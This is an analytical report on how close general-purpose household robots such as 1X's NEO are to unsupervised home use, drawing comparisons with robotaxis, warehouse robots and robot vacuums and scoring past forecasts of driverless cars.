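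1X sells NEO, a humanoid with a soft body, for $20,000 or $499 a month. At the launch in October 2025, the company said NEO would do simple things by itself, such as opening doors and fetching items, while 1X's operators handled harder chores. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot that month, an operator controlled everything it did, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes.

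Sources disagree on whether NEO has reached homes. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the first American homes to get it in late 2026, with operators steering it at first. Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, writes that it is already shipping to homes, while Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, described it in October as available for pre-order. Later that month, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) reported that NEO was on sale but was controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. It remains unclear how many robots have been delivered and exactly how much of their work is teleoperated.

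Tau Robotics announced a pilot of its robot cleaning service in July 2026, open to 1,000 households in San Francisco at $30 an hour, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash, and each costs $50,000 to make. Paying customers show that people want the service, but not that the robots are autonomous, because a company can charge the same price whether or not a person is controlling them.

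| Robot | Offer to households | Autonomous housework | Remotely controlled housework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X's NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | A few simple tasks, according to 1X | Most or all chores at first |
| Figure 03 | None yet; tests in rented homes | Tidying, bed-making and towels, 56% success | None in the 30-home test |
| Tesla's Optimus | None yet | Put a trash bag in an outdoor bin, in a Tesla training warehouse | People helped to control robots that served drinks at a 2024 event |
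| Tau Robotics | $30 an hour, pilot in San Francisco | Share not established | Share not established |

Optimus has the weakest public record of the four. In the trash demonstration, it picked up a bag, opened the lid and dropped the bag in. According to Rivière and Denain, it didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin, close the bag or walk anywhere with it.

Companies can't afford to have people steer these robots for long. If an operator costs $20 an hour, NEO's monthly fee would pay for 25 hours, or about 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. Tau could earn back the cost of a robot in about 1,700 hours of cleaning if the robot worked alone, but would need 5,000 hours if an operator steered it the whole time. Both figures leave out repairs, transport and all other costs. Teleoperation can still make sense at first, because it produces recordings for training, as it did for Coco's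 delivery robots.

Rivière and Denain think there would be a large market for a $20,000 robot that did laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability. A household that pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover that price in a little over two years, but only if the robot did nearly everything the cleaner does.

### Hands, cloth and new appliances

Robot hands are improving quickly. In July 2026, 1X showed new hands for NEO that could tighten a light bulb, assemble Lego and pick a grape. The Chinese report *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (爱范儿, 2026) explains that each hand and wrist can move in 25 independent ways, compared with about 27 for a person's. Tendon-like cords pull the fingers, and sensors in the skin measure pressure, sideways force and slipping. If a grape starts to slip, the robot can turn its fingers under it instead of squeezing harder. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) points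 out that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before such hands are much use for everyday chores.

It isn't clear how much touch matters, since Physical Intelligence's robots attempted their precise tasks with simple two-fingered grippers and no force sensing. But a camera can't measure how tightly a gripper is holding a wine glass, and the success rate was only about 52%, so touch sensing could still improve results.

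Some failures come from the robot's body, whatever software controls it. Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts by remote control, using a large pair of robot arms that neither they nor π0.7 had used to fold shirts before. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. The operators would surely have improved with practice, but the arms were probably part of the problem if even experts failed about one time in five.

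Cloth is hard for robots to handle because it has no fixed shape. A robot can describe a mug's position with a few numbers, but a crumpled shirt can lie in countless ways, and its folds can hide the sleeves. Each pull changes the shape of the whole garment. Trash bags and duvets pose the same problem on a larger scale, and bags can also tear.

Robots have been tested much less on new appliances than in new rooms. Washing machines differ in their dials, doors and drawers, and Rivière and Denain also mention changes in the state of a familiar machine, such as a dishwasher that is already nearly full. Coaching might help with some of this if an owner could explain the washing machine once. So far, Physical Intelligence's own researchers have done the coaching, and the robot needed further training before it could repeat the job alone.

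### Falls, batteries and safety standards

Many robots become safe when they stop, but a two-legged humanoid needs power to stay upright and falls over if the power fails. NEO weighs about 30 kg and is 1.68 metres tall, according to the maker's figures that Mchunu lists. If its weight is centred halfway up, a fall releases about 250 joules, four times the energy of a moving Starship delivery robot. NEO's soft covering should help when it bumps into someone, but gives less protection to a toddler if the robot falls on them. Physical Intelligence largely avoids this problem by putting its mobile robots on wheels, but they can't climb stairs.

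Legs and arms also use a lot of energy. NEO's battery lasts about four hours. If the robot is two to ten times slower than a person, the range Rivière and Denain give for household robots, one charge covers work that would take a person 24 minutes to two hours. This is enough for a load of laundry on most days, and the robot can recharge between chores, so the battery is a smaller obstacle than reliability.

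The main international safety standard for such machines is ISO 13482, first published in 2014. It covers personal care robots, including mobile "servant" robots, and requires makers to identify hazards and reduce the risks through design, protective measures and user instructions. ISO has also been working on a standard for robots that must balance actively, but it applies to industrial workplaces, where staff are trained and there are no small children.

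Standards of this kind are easier to apply to a machine with fixed rules. An inspector can check that a robot vacuum stops at a stair edge, but can't list everything a robot controlled by a model with billions of parameters might do with a kitchen knife. π0.5 sends movement targets straight to the motor controllers, with no separate software to detect collisions. This is acceptable in a supervised experiment, but a product for homes will probably need an independent layer that limits speed and force regardless of the model's output.

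Robot makers could gather evidence on injuries much faster than car companies can gather it on deaths. To show with 95% confidence that a robot hurts someone less than once in 10,000 hours, a company needs about 30,000 hours without an injury. A hundred robots working four hours a day would reach that total in 75 days. But a home that used its robot four hours a day would still have about one injury every seven years at a rate of one in 10,000 hours. Many parents would consider that too many.

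### Cameras in the home

A teleoperated robot lets its operator, a stranger, look around the house. 1X has said that owners decide when an operator may connect and can mark rooms as off limits, and that the software can blur people. These measures help, but an operator putting away laundry still has to see the bedroom and inside the drawers.

A home robot can leak private pictures even when nobody is operating it remotely. In 2020, test versions of a Roomba took photographs in people's homes, including one of a woman on the toilet, and workers hired to label the pictures posted some of them in online groups. Physical Intelligence's new service for developers runs its models on remote computers, so a home robot that used it would send out camera images even while working autonomously. Running the model on the robot would avoid the need to send these images, but makers would still want recordings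 of failed chores.

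## What sets the pace across the cases

No general-purpose household robot has entered unsupervised service yet, so the other four groups' records are the best guide to how long one will take. The table's dates for the first group are for Kiva's warehouse robots and Komatsu's mine trucks. Its dates for the third group are for Starship's delivery robots rather than Mars rovers, which have no customers.

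| | Warehouse robots and mine trucks | Robotaxis | Delivery robots and rovers | Robot vacuum cleaners | General-purpose household robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2005 for both | 2010 | 2015 | 1989, on simulated dirt | 2010 for towels; 2025 for several chores in unfamiliar homes |
| First unsupervised service | 2006 and 2008 | 2020 | 2018 | 2001 | None yet |
| Wide service | 2012 and about 2020 | About 2026 | Only in Finland so far | About 2004 | None yet |
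| Control of the site | Nearly complete | Almost none | Almost none | The owner clears the floor | Little, since tidying is part of the job |
| Range of tasks | One | One | One | One | Dozens |
| Harm from an error | Small behind a warehouse fence; can kill in a mine | Can kill | A bruise or broken bone; a lost rover | A dirty patch | Anything from a broken plate to an injured child |
| Option to stop | Nearly always | Often dangerous in traffic | Yes, except on crossings and ramps | Always | Usually on wheels; a robot on legs can fall |
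| Precision needed | Low, since the robot only carries | About 10 cm | Several centimetres | Very low | A few centimetres for towels, far less for keys |
| Human help available | Staff on site | Remote assistants | Remote assistants; for rovers, people on Earth after a delay | The owner | The owner, or a remote operator who sees into the home |

The wait from first demonstration to first service was about one year for Kiva, three for Komatsu and Starship, ten for robotaxis and twelve for vacuum cleaners. A long wait can mean that nobody was paying for the work or that the parts cost too much. For vacuum cleaners, ten of the twelve years passed before iRobot paid for a prototype, so their longer wait doesn't show that vacuuming is harder to automate than driving.

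Demonstrations also differ in how much they prove. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. In 2010, Google's team completed all ten of its routes and the PR2 folded all 50 of its towels, so both demonstrations were much better than that. Robotaxis were in service ten years later, whereas after sixteen years towel-folding robots have reached a commercial laundry but not unsupervised service in ordinary homes.

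### Pairs that differ mainly in one factor

Mine trucks and robotaxis are both heavy vehicles that follow a detailed map, and the main difference is that a mine's operator can keep people out. Mine trucks took three years to go from trial to service, while robotaxis took ten. Mine trucks then took about twelve more years to reach wide service, and robotaxis about six. Controlling the site seems to bring the first service sooner but slow the spread afterwards, probably because somebody has to prepare each new mine.

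Delivery robots and robotaxis both operate among pedestrians, but a delivery robot is light, slow and usually able to stop. Different start dates could also explain part of the gap in development time, because image recognition improved so much after 2012. Cruise and Baidu are therefore fairer comparisons with Starship than Waymo is. Both began in 2013, a year before Starship, and took nine years to reach driverless service, while Starship took about four. The comparison is still imperfect because a pavement robot meets cars only when it crosses a road.

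Comparing two kinds of warehouse robot is one way to isolate the effect of grasping. Kiva's robots and warehouse picking arms each do one job on a site that the owner controls, but only the arms have to grip objects of many shapes. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. In the Science Robotics editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) reports that these machines had sorted over 100 million packages in four years. That puts their first large-scale work around 2021, fifteen years after Kiva's first permanent site.

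Goldberg calls these machines fully autonomous, although they drop a package a few times an hour and people help when that happens. They produced 22 years of robot data while sorting those packages, or about 520 packages an hour. At that rate, three drops an hour would be a success rate of 99.4%. Even with one task and a site arranged for it, grasping took much longer than carrying to become autonomous, and it is still less reliable.

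Robot vacuums and housekeeping robots work in the same homes. Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist in Brussels, owns a robot vacuum, a robot lawnmower and a window-cleaning robot, and finds each of them good at a single job. If he forgets to open a door, the vacuum leaves that room uncleaned. A housekeeping robot would have to open the door itself, and doors are hard enough for robots that three of the fifteen tasks in the Robot Olympics involved them. A housekeeping robot must both handle a wide range of tasks and grasp things, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The warehouse comparison suggests that grasping alone accounts for a good part of the delay.

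### How far so few cases can support a cause

With five groups and six possible factors, some factor could easily match the results by luck. Suppose a factor has no effect, and each group is equally likely to have it or not. The chance that it perfectly separates the fast groups from the slow ones, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of six such factors does so is 1 − (15/16)⁶, or about 32%.

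The real factors aren't independent either. Heavy, fast machines do more harm and are harder to stop safely, so the table can't show which matters more. Companies also tended to start with jobs that looked feasible. The effect of task range is the hardest to measure because only one group has a wide range of tasks, and it hasn't finished.

Comparisons within one company are more convincing because they hold the staff, the budget and most of the technology constant. Waymo's cars carried the public on city streets five years before they did so on freeways, where stopping is harder. Amazon had robots that carried shelves long before it had robots that could pick items from them. Roborock's vacuum with an arm cleans floors far more reliably than it tidies them. Together with the pairs, these comparisons are fairly good evidence that the pace depends on whether entry is controlled, whether the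 robot can stop without causing harm, and whether it has to grasp things. The evidence that human help affects the pace is much weaker, since every group has had some.

### Levine's reasons for faster progress

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel asked Sergey Levine why robots wouldn't repeat the long wait for driverless cars. Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence and has an obvious interest in household robots arriving soon, gave four reasons for optimism.

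One is that perception has improved. In 2009, Levine says, a team could engineer a very good demonstration but would then struggle to make the system work more generally. He says this makes 2025 a better year to start than 2009, but does not claim that housework is easier than driving. The robotaxi record gives a rough idea of how much time a better start saves. Companies that began after image recognition improved still took seven to nine years, two to four years less than before. Household robots may gain more, since they also start from models trained on the web, but perception was a larger part of the problem for cars than it is for a robot that has to fold a shirt.

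Levine's best argument is that robots can correct many household mistakes and learn from them. He notes that no parent would leave a teenager to learn driving alone, but that many would let a child wash dishes unsupervised. A robot that corrects a mistake finishes the chore and gains an example of what to avoid. This fits the record of vacuum cleaners and delivery robots, which entered service early because their errors did little harm. But the robot has to notice the mistake, and a jumper shrinking in a hot wash is harder to notice than a crooked fold because the damage doesn't show until the cycle ends.

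Models also supply common sense, which Levine defines as reasonable guesses about things the robot hasn't experienced. A current model can work out what might happen from a sign warning of a slippery floor, which no car could do in 2009. This should help with rare situations, but it helps less with the movements themselves. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, gave the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and then gets a backpack with buckles. A language model can explain what a buckle is for, but it isn't clear that the robot could open it.

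Finally, developers can start with a small scope and widen it. Levine expects people to work alongside the robots at first and teach them on the job, much as his company's researchers coached its robots by voice.

Robot vacuum cleaners started with a small scope in 2001 and have hardly widened it since, because a disc on wheels can't do much else. A robot with two arms could keep learning new chores, but it might not learn them quickly. Patel objected that companies had already deployed chatbots to huge numbers of people without an obvious cycle in which use makes the models better at every job. Levine replied that the cycle exists but still depends on engineers, who study what the models do and then change them. If robots depend on engineers in the same way, a larger fleet will produce more data without speeding up progress in proportion.

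### Mature hardware, one task and regulated roads

Matthias Plappert, a researcher who worked on OpenAI's robot hand, argues on his blog that driverless cars had three advantages that home robots lack: mature hardware, a single task and regulated roads.

Hardware reliability also strongly affects the pace. Google could buy a car that would run for years and add sensors and a computer, but humanoid developers have had less reliable machines. Understanding AI reports that Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for five to fifteen minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down. After a long time in the field, a few of Agility Robotics' Digit robots began to collapse whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been bending slightly with every step, until crouching pulled a cable loose. The fault took thousands of steps to develop, so a laboratory demonstration would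 not have revealed it. A wheeled base avoids many of these faults, though, and wheeled robots can do most chores on one floor.

Handling many tasks is a problem for a robot's software as well as its hands. Levine wants an owner to be able to describe the household's routine once and have the robot follow it for six months or a year, without having to ask for each T-shirt. As of summer 2026, Physical Intelligence's model could keep about 15 minutes of its own work in memory by compressing what it had seen into text. Théophile Gervet of the startup Genesis AI thinks robotics companies can leave long plans to the makers of general AI models. *Understanding AI* doubts that planning can be separated so neatly from the rest of the work, because people often change a plan when they learn something halfway through a step.

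Plappert's point about regulation is the weakest. ASME's *What the Home of the Future is Missing Today* quotes Siddharth Srivastava, a roboticist at Arizona State University, making a similar case that traffic rules limit what other people on the road may do, while homes have no lanes or traffic lights. He is right, but driverless cars have to obey the rules too, and Waymo's worst recent problems came from school buses, police signals and closed lanes. A household robot breaks no law if it puts mugs on the wrong shelf. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* argues that humanoids have a harder job than cars because homes vary much more than highways. Variety does make a general robot harder to build, but the Roomba coped with it in 2002 because its mistakes did no serious harm.

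Jason Corso (2026), a roboticist at the University of Michigan, says in *Beyond the CES hype* that the car industry succeeded by solving one problem at a time, from cruise control to lane following, and that the home robot industry should do the same. Steve Cousins of Relay Robotics, which makes hotel delivery robots, tells ASME that starting with a general design adds so much complexity that nobody gets any value from it.

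Driverless cars didn't quite develop this way, though it is good business advice. Waymo aimed at full autonomy from early on and limited where its cars drove, while Tesla added one driver-assistance feature after another and reached unsupervised service about five years after Waymo. For household robots, the equivalent of Waymo's approach would be a robot that does many chores in a few carefully chosen homes.

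### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, the iRobot co-founder, thinks most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that three successes of machine learning (speech recognition, image labelling and language models) all relied on engineers to prepare the data first, although people often describe them as having learned everything from raw data. The engineers used methods from older technologies for recording and transmitting sound, pictures and text. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, a technique that owes much to work on telephone networks. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back, so a system that learns from video never receives the touch information that hands rely on.

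Human hands use a lot of touch sensing. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

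But she did light the match. Losing touch made her slower and clumsier, and household robots are already slow and clumsy, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot needs touch to do the job. It may also understate the value of touch, since she had learned to light matches with full feeling and could still sense forces in the rest of her hand. A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking.

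Two results since then count against the strong form of his claim. Brooks cited the Robot Olympics, a list of everyday tasks, to show how far robots are from human dexterity. About three months later, Physical Intelligence's robot had done ten of those tasks by sight. Each task took a lot of teaching; turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of recordings. Figure, one of the two companies Brooks singled out for relying on video, then showed in its 30-home test that recordings of people help robots a great deal.

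The claim may still hold in a weaker form, with touch mattering most for harder tasks and for raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. Toys, bedding and towels tolerate imprecise handling, and Brooks himself quotes the inventor of the Robot Olympics saying that a robot can fold towels with simple pinches, no sense of touch and an accuracy of 1 to 3 centimetres.

### The 100,000-year data gap

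Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disputes how soon. He estimates that a person would take about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large models. The largest set of robot data he knew of in 2025 contained about one year of recordings, which many robots had gathered in less than a year. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

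The reading time is plausible. Large language models in 2024 trained on around 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 95,000 years to read them all. The figure's relevance to robots is less clear, because the comparison rests on several assumptions.

Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. π0.5 used 400 hours of wheeled-robot recordings, roughly one two-millionth of the 100,000 years of data behind language models, but it also drew on that larger pool by learning from the web. Understanding AI reports that in August 2026 two startups, Generalist and Skild AI, each announced a model that could do a new task after a single demonstration. One demonstration is enough only because the model has already been trained on so much data, but this still makes each extra chore far easier to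 add.

The alarming number is based on data collection staying at the 2025 rate, which is almost certainly wrong. If robots gathered one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount each year, they would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. More money could also speed up collection. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a blog post, puts the cost of collecting enough data in one year at about $1 billion. At $20 an hour, that would pay for about 5,700 years of teleoperation, so the post's estimate must be based on robots needing much less data than Goldberg's figure. The full 100,000 years would cost about $17.5 billion in wages, not much more than the $16 billion Waymo raised in February 2026. Collecting it all in one year would also take over 400,000 full-time operators and their robots.

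**Goldberg counts only data recorded from robots.** He wants video paired with the commands that moved the robot. He thinks simulation helps little with manipulation, although it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Walking is easier to simulate because, as the head of one robot company told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." A gripper bends what it touches, and friction depends on surface details too small to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass of water. Defenders of simulation can answer that a robot could practise choosing and reaching in simulation and learn delicate contact on real objects.

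Goldberg is also sceptical of video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but computers can't yet recover exact finger movements from flat images. Figure's result suggests he was too pessimistic, at least for chores that don't need such precision. Figure's collection grows by 2,100 years of recordings a year, so it would reach 100,000 years in about 48 years at the present rate, or in under five at ten times that rate.

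**Measuring the gap in hours assumes that an hour of one kind of data is worth as much as an hour of another.** Ambi's 22 years of recordings are all of packages, so a household robot would learn little about cooking from them. Variety matters as well as quantity, as Physical Intelligence found when it varied the number of training homes. The assumption therefore makes the gap look smaller than it is for data from a single job, and larger than it is for data from many different homes.

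Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general. Engineers would combine learned models with older methods that they can test piece by piece, sell robots that do one job reliably, and use the data from that job to teach them related jobs. Ambi's robots moved from sorting packages to stacking them in this way. He also gives the example of Waymo's cars learning to merge on highways, which is less encouraging now that Waymo's freeway service is suspended. The approach is harder to use in homes than in package sorting, because household robots need varied data to become useful, but few people will let in robots that aren't useful yet. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would need 300 years to collect 100,000 years of data, and a fleet of 100,000 would need three years.

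Other roboticists disagree about how much of this data is necessary. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate on the question and was published alongside Goldberg's editorial. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As its training set grew to cover more tasks, it began to recover from errors in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Rus's team uses sensors to record people's movements and fingertip pressure as they cook, which would supply some of what Brooks says is missing.

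Aude Billard replied that real-world data is scarce and that more of it, without some underlying structure, could produce brittle systems. Leslie Kaelbling worried about safety, since a system that nobody understands may work until it suddenly fails. Tedrake himself expects robots to need both data and models. That seems right, and the two sides may be talking about different kinds of failure. More data should help a robot recover from a badly cut apple, but it can't show that the robot will never swing the knife towards someone.

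### How many nines a home needs

Corso says home robots must work safely 99.999% of the time, the same as cars, because one mistake could leave a burner on, miss a pill or let someone fall in the shower. Those are serious examples, but most household errors are nothing like them. The success rate a robot needs depends on how often it has the chance to make a particular error and on how often its owner would put up with it. The tolerances below are guesses:

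| Error | Chances per day | How often a household might accept it | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a toy on the floor | 14 | Once a day | 93% |
| Breaks a plate | 20 | Once in three months | 99.94% |
| Leaves a burner on | 1 | Once in 30 years | 99.99% |
| Falls on a child | 50 | Once in 10,000 years | More than eight nines |

The requirement for toys is achievable, and the better warehouse arms roughly meet the one for plates. The requirement for not falling on a child is far stricter. The owner of one robot would never notice the difference between one fall in 1,000 years and one in 10,000, but a company with a million robots would have 1,000 such accidents a year at the first rate and 100 at the second.

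Robots in homes may need to be more reliable than cars on roads at avoiding deaths. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate in 2013 was one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, approximately. If 100 million homes each ran a robot for four hours a day, the same hourly rate would kill about 40,000 people a year, more than died on American roads in 2013. To keep deaths to 100 a year, the robots would have to be about 400 times safer per hour than human drivers. By the rule used for cars, a company would need 4.4 billion hours without a death to show this, which would take 100,000 robots 30 years at four hours a day.

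No company can wait that long, so the safety of household robots will have to come mostly from making serious harm physically difficult, as it did with robot vacuums. A maker can limit a robot's weight, speed and force, put it on wheels, and keep it away from stoves, medicines and bathrooms. An owner loses little if the robot doesn't cook, whereas a taxi that couldn't cross junctions would be useless. Narrowing the tasks gives up some of the benefit of a general-purpose robot, but it lets a company start with 99.9% reliability on laundry instead of 99.999999% on everything.

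Legs make this much harder. Brooks calculates that a humanoid twice as large in every dimension needs eight times the energy, because mass grows with the cube of size. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, since the larger robot also falls twice as far. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot, but most kitchens are too small for that. According to Understanding AI, 1X told the Wall Street Journal that families with young children can't join the testing programme for NEO, even though that robot is light and soft.

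That exclusion makes sense for a test, but children can turn up anyway. When Relay put its first delivery robot into a hotel, the robot's cameras showed the team the bare toes of a three-year-old who had come to hug it. Drunk guests have also knocked the robots over, although Cousins says the guests usually try to pick them up.

### Homes or factories first

The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests that humanoids may enter homes before factories, though many people assume the reverse. One argument for this is that households can tolerate slow work, and some companies are now designing home robots with this in mind. Koetsier (2026), in *This $3,555 Humanoid Robot Is Slow, Basic, Cheap. Mission Accomplished*, describes Flourish 1, a deliberately basic home robot from a San Francisco startup. If it lasted three years, it would cost about $3.25 a day before repairs and electricity,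 so it wouldn't have to do much to be worth having.

Slow work is less of a problem for factories than this argument assumes. A robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed but runs day and night does 42 hours of human work a week, about the same as one full-time employee. A pharmaceutical warehouse in China already uses a robot made by Galbot that took around 40 seconds to move each box when a reporter from Understanding AI saw it in May 2026. Galbot says its newer robots are twice as fast.

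Frequent failures are worse for a factory than slow work. A stuck robot in a factory holds up everything behind it, while one in a home delays only its own chore. But a factory has a technician nearby, whereas a household robot may stay stuck until someone comes home. Factories can also put a fence around a robot, as Agility still does with its humanoids, and give it the same few objects all day. Galbot's robot needs about five minutes of training for each new product, which is easy to arrange in a warehouse but would be tiresome in a home.

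Robots can reach homes before warehouses. The Roomba, for example, was on sale four years before Kiva's first permanent warehouse opened. It came first because it was cheap, it did one job in which mistakes mattered little, and its owner could rescue it. A slow wheeled robot that folded laundry and picked up toys could succeed for the same reasons, perhaps before humanoids are common in factories. Warehouses and laundries are already ahead of homes in work that needs careful grasping all day without help.

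## Forecasts of driverless cars and of household robots

Nearly all dated forecasts of household robots cannot be scored yet, so the best way to judge them is by how forecasts of driverless cars turned out. Company leaders made the largest errors. Rodney Brooks, the iRobot co-founder, was less optimistic than they were, but he predicted that one kind of robotaxi service would arrive at least eight years later than it did. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took an even-odds bet on robotaxis in 2016, was off by less than three years.

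### Company promises from 2015 to 2019

Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* collects the dated statements that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made about self-driving up to April 2019. Electrek (2016) reprinted the press release containing Ford's promise, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* reported BMW's and Volvo's plans that same month.

| Made | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
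| December 2015 | Musk: "complete autonomy" | About the end of 2017 | Tesla first gave rides with no employee in the car in January 2026 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing" | 2021 | Missed; the Ford-backed Argo AI gave up before it had a driverless service |
| August 2016 | BMW and Volvo: driverless cars of their own | 2021 | Missed by both |
| October 2016 | Musk: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed; in February 2018 Musk promised it within six months, and missed again |
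| April 2019 | Musk: "over a million robo taxis on the road" | 2020 | Tesla had none that year |

The first of these took ten years instead of two. Musk also repeatedly postponed his date for full self-driving. In June 2015 he expected it in three years, in April 2017 in about two years, and in November 2018 in about one year. Forecasts that always put success a year or two away give little information. Musk also expected a million robotaxis in 2020, but Tesla only passed a million unsupervised miles in September 2026.

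Tesla's published plan of July 2016 implied a later date than Musk gave. Tesla expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about 6 billion miles of driving, and customers' cars were adding just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate the driving alone would have taken five and a half years, until early 2022, though the fleet was growing, which would have shortened this. In the meantime, Musk was telling people that they would soon be able to sleep at the wheel.

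In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reproduces his 2017 list of twenty predictions by car and technology executives. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true. This is weaker evidence than eighteen separate failures would be, because the executives were all relying on the same technology and Brooks doesn't count cars that get remote help.

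The companies had reasons to name early dates, which could help them sell software and recruit staff. Brooks points out that many Tesla buyers paid in advance for self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis. Ford announced its 2021 target on the same day as a plan to double its Silicon Valley staff.

Some people in the industry were publicly sceptical. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* that the industry was "not even close" to Level 5, meaning a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions without human help. He was right, and no company claims Level 5 today. But Waymo opened a taxi service without Level 5 by limiting where its cars drove.

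### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen bets of this kind. He lost, because only Phoenix clearly had such a service by the deadline.

Waymo began dispatching cars in its tenth metropolitan area on 24 February 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). The wait was therefore about a third longer than Christiano had allowed, while Musk's "complete autonomy" took five times as long as he had promised. Christiano had no product to sell and stood to lose money if he was wrong.

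He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He argued mostly on general grounds that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology can't do yet. He gave the ten cities a 60% chance in April 2016 and had lowered it to less than 50% by 2018. In 2023, he thought 30% to 40% would have been reasonable at the start, and that 10% would have been about as bad a forecast as 60%.

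A lost bet like this should change our views only modestly. Suppose a sceptic had given the ten cities a 10% chance. The sceptic would have expected a miss with 90% probability and Christiano with 40%, so the miss favours the sceptic by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. Making the bet a dozen times doesn't strengthen the evidence, because all the bets depended on the same event.

Christiano's account also goes against the usual story that experts were wildly optimistic. The three people he talked to who worked on self-driving cars thought even odds were crazy. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that engineers and chief executives had different expectations, and the public mostly heard from the chief executives.

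In July 2023, Christiano gave a reader a new forecast. His median was January 2026 for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo announced its tenth area in February 2026. A strict judge might pick a later date, because riders in the four newest areas needed an invitation, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), and Waymo didn't open San Antonio to everyone until October. Either way, his median was within about a year of the actual date.

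By 2023, driverless taxis were already running in Phoenix, so he only had to guess how fast a working service would spread. He was probably not much wiser than in 2016, and he said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements. Nobody has a comparable service using household robots, so forecasting them is more like forecasting robotaxis in 2016.

### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to mark them every year until 2050. Most of them say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. These are the main ones about driverless cars:

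| Prediction | No earlier than | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened a less restricted service around Phoenix in October 2020 | Slightly too late, if the suburbs count |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area | 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 | At least eight years too late |
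| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo reached ten areas in February 2026, without the shared use | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in fifteen metropolitan areas in October 2026 | Probably right |
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None exists | Right |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | No city has done so | First date right, second doubtful |

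This record is less impressive than it looks, because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens early. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" next to every item would be right about all of them until the first one happened. Only the ban on human drivers also has a latest date in the table, and Brooks now says that date is in grave danger. His list was useful in 2018 as a warning against the executives' dates, but it is much less useful for predicting when things will happen.

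Brooks's least accurate prediction is the one about driverless taxis that go anywhere within an area. He agrees that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this" but doesn't think it meets the prediction, because people help the cars remotely. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for cases where a company appears to have done something early but has delivered less than people were promised.

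Brooks has a point that today's self-driving cars differ from what was promised. In 2018, he writes, the term meant a car that needed no human help, and many people expected to own one. Today it usually means a taxi supported by remote staff. But a car that receives only advice from remote staff still counts as autonomous under the definition used here. Robotaxis also probably need help less often than Brooks thought. He wrote in January 2026 that they were believed to need it every few miles, whereas Hubbard's figures for California imply one assisted stop about every 200 miles.

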